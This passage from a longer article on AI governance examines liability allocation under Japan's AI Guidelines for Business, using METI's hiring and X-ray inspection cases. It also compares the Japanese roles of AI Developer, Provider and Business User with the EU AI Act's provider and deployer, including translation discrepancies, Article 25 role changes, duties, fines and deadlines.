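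Employer C would probably be using assistive AI, because under U-7 i a person should judge each applicant. If so, a court would judge C by its own hiring decision, and C could not defend a discriminatory rejection by citing B's ranking.

### The missed blade

METI's visual-inspection case illustrates the second category. A bag manufacturer pays an inspection company to check its bags for metal. The inspection company combines an X-ray machine with image-recognition AI from a developer, and sends uncertain images to human inspectors. Under set conditions, the AI finds about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or more. The process is more accurate than manual inspection and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious miss, it fails to detect a two-centimetre cutter blade behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

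METI reaches a different result for each company:

- **The bag manufacturer** is liable to the customer under the Product Liability Act, whether or not it was careless.
- **The inspection company** is both AI Provider and AI Business User, because one of its divisions set up the system for another. METI thinks it highly likely that the AI is substitutive. The company would not be negligent if it had chosen sensibly which images people should review, used experienced reviewers, and kept checking whether the AI's performance had declined.
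- **The AI Developer** is unlikely to be liable to the customer if its AI was as accurate as a reasonable inspector and met the standard agreed with the inspection company. It also needed to explain the AI's limits and where human review should remain.

The manufacturer might therefore have to compensate the customer without being able to recover the money from either of the other two. Its contract with the inspection company required only "commercially reasonable care and skill" and set no detection rate. A clearer contract, of the sort called for in item 7(4), could have changed the outcome between the companies.

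METI also lists the guideline items that bear on this case. The developer is only an AI Developer, but METI cites P-2 and U-2, which are addressed to providers and business users, as well as D-6. A company that read only the items for its own role would miss some of the measures METI considers relevant to its liability.

The study group did not consider cases involving open-source AI or cases in which the AI Developer, AI Provider and AI Business User are three separate businesses, as A, B and C are. In the closest case, a lawyer relies on precedents invented by a research tool, which a software firm built by fine-tuning another company's language model. METI treats the tool as assistive and finds it hard to imagine the suppliers' liability becoming an issue. It avoids a three-way split by classing each supplier as both an AI Developer and an AI Provider, although the guidelines' examples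 would make the model company only an AI Developer.

### The argument over voluntary allocation

Some of the criticism has come from the government's own officials and advisers. In slides for the study group's first meeting, in August 2025, METI's secretariat said the link between the guidelines and liability was unclear, and that businesses might ignore the guidelines as a result. Members of both ministries' expert panels had already asked for work on liability. The appendix to version 1.2 still says that there is no clear standard for who is responsible after an accident, and that some businesses may give up on AI because they cannot estimate their risk.

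The ministries argue for leaving the division of responsibility to contracts because the risk depends on how a company supplies a service and how the customer uses it, as well as on the quality of the AI. A fixed division would often put the risk on a business that could not control it. METI adds that Japan's policy is to rely on existing law and soft law, and to consider new rules only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to handle voluntarily.

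This argument is reasonable for companies that can negotiate with each other, but much weaker for the job applicant, who has no say in the contracts between A, B and C and may never see them. The Product Liability Act would not help the applicant, because the screening service is software. The applicant would probably have to show that C, or one of its suppliers, was negligent, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

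## Translation and the EU AI Act's provider and deployer

A Japanese company that also does business in Europe has to keep track of two sets of role names that look alike in English but do not match. A firm that only trains models is an AI Developer under Japan's guidelines and may well be a "provider" under the EU AI Act. The confusion comes partly from the EU's choice of words and partly from the translation of the guidelines.

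### User, operator, accountability

利用者 is the ordinary Japanese word for "user". The official English name of the third role, AI Business User, makes it clear that the role is for organisations, but the translators did not use it everywhere. A footnote on copyright in the English edition has "AI users" where the Japanese text has AI利用者. The Japanese text also uses 利用者 without "AI" for users in general, for example in the item on user support (利用者支援), so the word does not always mean an AI Business User.

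"Non-business user" is more misleading, because it includes people who never touch the AI, such as the rejected job applicant.

Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, calls the document the "AI Service Providers Guidelines" in the title of its English article and the "AI Business Operators Guidelines" in the first sentence. The second translation is much closer, because 事業者 means "business operator" and in these guidelines covers all three roles as well as public bodies. A retailer that only uses AI could reasonably conclude from the first translation that the guidelines did not apply to it.

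"Operator" is also ambiguous. In the EU AI Act it is a collective term for six kinds of actor, listed in *Actors* by the Austrian regulator RTR: providers, product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and deployers. If Japan added the fourth role that an official suggested in February 2026, the "AI operator" (AI運用者), the term would mean only the business that runs a system.

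The usual Japanese equivalent of "accountability" is 説明責任, literally "responsibility to explain". The Mission of Japan to the EU (欧州連合日本政府代表部) uses it for the EU Act's "accountability framework" in *EU AI規則の概要* (2024). In the guidelines, MIC and METI instead write the English word in Japanese script, アカウンタビリティ. They explain in footnote 44 of the English edition that they deal with disclosure under transparency. Accountability in the guidelines means taking actual and legal responsibility for AI and putting in place whatever that requires, so it includes the items on contracts and on naming a responsible person. A company does not fully meet the principle just by publishing an explanation of its AI.

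### Where the English edition differs

Some of the differences between the provisional English translation and the Japanese original affect what the ministries ask of a business.

Under the safety principle, the Japanese text uses "should" for avoiding harm to life, body and property, and the weaker "it is important" for avoiding harm to people's minds. The English translation uses "should" for both. The Japanese text also lets businesses carry out the guidelines voluntarily and with regard to their limited resources. The English translation has them "positively process these activities with limited resources", which a small firm is unlikely to recognise as a concession. The English definition of physical AI says it acts "without human intervention". The Japanese definition has no equivalent phrase and refers to actuators and direct effects on the physical world.

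One English footnote could lead a company to misidentify its role. It describes in-context learning as a way for AI Business Users to "train" generative AI without updating its parameters. In version 1.2, in-context learning does not count as training, so it does not make anyone an AI Developer.

### The EU provider

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies to companies outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output.

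Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act sets two conditions for being a provider, which Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter on International Legal Affairs* (2025) reproduces almost word for word. A person or body must develop an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or have one developed. It must also place the system or model on the market under its own name or trademark, or put the system into service under that name. Whether it charges money makes no difference. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and fit into many other systems.

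The Mission translates "provider" as 提供者, the obvious Japanese word, but the EU provider and Japan's AI提供者 don't match exactly. An AI提供者 builds AI, usually developed by someone else, into a service and supplies it. The EU role combines development with supply, so it covers both an AI Developer that sells a general-purpose model and an AI Provider that builds a system and sells it under its own brand. The EU Act's "downstream provider" is closer to the Japanese AI Provider, since it supplies an AI system containing a model, whether its own or another company's.

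The phrase about having a system developed is also easy to mistranslate. The Mission correctly uses 開発させ ("causes to be developed"), since the Act means a body that commissions a system. *EU AI 規則（AI Act）公布* (矢田, 2024), a summary for the Daiwa Institute of Research, instead refers to someone who has an "already developed" (開発済み) system. On that reading, a firm that bought a finished system and sold it under its own name would always meet the definition. The Act treats such a firm as a provider under a separate rule, Article 25, which covers only high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights.

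When a company commissions an AI system, the EU AI Act can assign roles differently from the Japanese guidelines. In the ministries' example of a factory that inspects its products with AI, the contractor that builds the model is the AI Developer. Under the EU Act, if the factory commissioned the whole system and put it into service under its own name, the factory could be the provider and the contractor might have no role.

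### The EU deployer

Article 3(4) of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. This role is close to Japan's AI Business User. The English terms were also close at first, because the European Commission's 2021 draft used the term "user". The European Parliament replaced it with "deployer", and the final Act kept the change.

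One justification in parliamentary records for the term "deployer" was that "user" would conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Yesiltuna (2026) found this explanation incomplete, since the GDPR does not define "user" and uses the word only three times, all in its introductory recitals. Conflict with product law was a better reason, because the EU's medical device rules, for example, already define "user".

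The EU publishes its laws in its 24 official languages, so Japanese writers have no authentic version to copy. Even the official versions differ, with Italian keeping *deployer* and German using *Betreiber*, which means "operator". In Japanese, 欧州連合日本政府代表部 and the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU 人工知能法 （AI Act）* (2024) both use 導入者, "one who introduces". 矢田 writes デプロイヤー, the English word in Japanese script, and glosses it as 利用者, which helps general readers but invites confusion with AI利用者. Outside EU law, *AI 開発者と AI 導入者*, a policy paper from the software trade body BSA, uses 導入者 for any company that uses an AI system, such as a bank that screens loan applications.

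Mistakes also occur with the English loanwords. In a list of deployers' duties, 矢田 says the employer must inform workers about AI in the workplace as a プロバイダー (provider), but the employer has this duty as a deployer.

### The search for an official table

The ministries have published a table of overseas references, 総務省's *別添9.海外ガイドライン等の参照先* (2026), which links passages of the guidelines to passages in ten foreign and international texts. It does not match the roles in the guidelines to roles in those texts. The EU Act passages it cites include two recitals and the list of high-risk uses, but not the definitions in Article 3.

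Two comparisons with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, do not match the three Japanese roles to American equivalents either. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets the framework's terms beside the Japanese principles and repeats the special meaning of accountability. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares 39 topics and links three appendices of the guidelines to the three roles. It lists "No differences noted" for 33 topics, including accountability and transparency, which according to a footnote means only that the comparison identified no major conceptual difference. Someone who read only *Crosswalk 2* would miss the special meaning of accountability in *Crosswalk 1*.

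A conversion table therefore has to come from the definitions. The one below is unofficial and gives only the usual result.

| Under the guidelines | Usual EU equivalent | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Developer | EU provider of a general-purpose model, or of a system it markets itself | No such role for pure research, or for a contractor whose client markets the system |
| AI Provider | EU provider of an AI system | May be only an importer or distributor if it passes on another firm's system under that firm's name |
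| AI Business User | EU deployer | Also an EU provider if it builds a system for its own use, or if Article 25 applies |
| Non-business user | Private user or affected person | Neither is an "operator" |

### The CV-screening companies in Europe

Suppose the three companies from the recruitment example do business in the EU. A offers its language model there, B sells its CV-screening service under its own name, and C uses the service to rank applicants.

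Under the EU AI Act, A, the AI Developer, is a provider of a general-purpose AI model. It must document the model, give companies like B the information they need to build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. If the model could only read CVs, A would probably not be a provider under the Act, because Article 3(3) covers only AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It would still be an AI Developer under the guidelines.

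Under the EU AI Act, B is the provider of the screening system and C is the deployer. Validaitor's *Providers, Deployers and High-Risk AI Under the EU AI Act* reaches the same general result for services that score applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. B could hardly claim the exemption for a service that evaluates applicants from their personal data.

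If B fine-tunes A's model on past CVs, B becomes an AI Developer as well as an AI Provider under the guidelines. Under the EU AI Act, B remains the provider of the screening system, and the only new question is whether it has also become the provider of a general-purpose model.

The European Commission addressed that question in guidelines of July 2025. A company that modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The company's duties as a model provider cover only the modification.

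B would be far below the threshold. If A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and each token takes about as much computation in fine-tuning as in the original training, B would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. With 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and three passes through the data, B would use 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of A's total.

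The Japanese test therefore covers far more companies, including any that remove a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The Commission's threshold exempts companies like B from the duties of a model provider, but the amount of computation is no better a measure of risk than whether the parameters have changed.

### How a company changes role

Under the guidelines, a company gains a role when it takes on a new activity, and nobody else loses one. The EU has a specific rule for high-risk systems in Article 25. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the EU provider if it does any of the following:

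- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system under the Act. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and help, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the system was rebranded, the companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.

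In the third case, C cancels B's service and has its recruiters rank applicants with an ordinary office chatbot. Under the guidelines, C is still an AI Business User, although it may be ignoring the supplier's terms. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, C has arguably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and become its provider. C would then have much the same duties as a company that built a screening product.

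The EU AI Act also gives the provider of a high-risk system more leverage over its suppliers than Japan's guidelines give an AI Provider over an AI Developer. The Act requires the provider and the suppliers of the system's components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The guidelines only ask the AI Provider to "encourage" the AI Developer to re-examine its model for bias.

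### Duties, fines and dates

Much of the substance is similar. The guidelines ask B to test and document its service, and the EU Act requires it to do both. The Act also requires B to run a quality management system, assess whether its service complies before selling it, attach a CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and register the service in an EU database. Under the Act, C must follow B's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI on them.

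Under Article 27, some EU deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The exemption is for critical infrastructure. The Mission's summary largely reverses this rule, listing the deployers that must make the assessment as exempt. C, as an ordinary private employer, would not have to make one.

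If B or C breached its duties, the fine could reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to A as a model provider, according to 矢田. Ignoring the Japanese guidelines carries no fine.

B and C have time to prepare because the European Union has postponed the Act's duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Japanese summaries from 2024 still give 2 August 2026 for the Annex III duties.

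The postponement does not cover A's duties for new general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026. These include designing chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, which would matter to B if its service also interviewed applicants by chat.

### The people affected

The Japanese term 業務外利用者 covers both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a rejected job applicant. Under the EU AI Act, the chatbot user is not a deployer because the use is personal, while the job applicant is an "affected person". According to Yesiltuna, European Parliament committees considered other names for affected persons while the Act was before Parliament, including "end recipient" and "AI subject". The environment and health committee argued that patients needed a separate name because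 doctors, not patients, use medical AI.

Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the AI's part in a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. An applicant whom C rejected based on B's ranking could probably use this right. Under the Japanese guidelines, C is also expected to give an explanation, but the applicant has no right to one.
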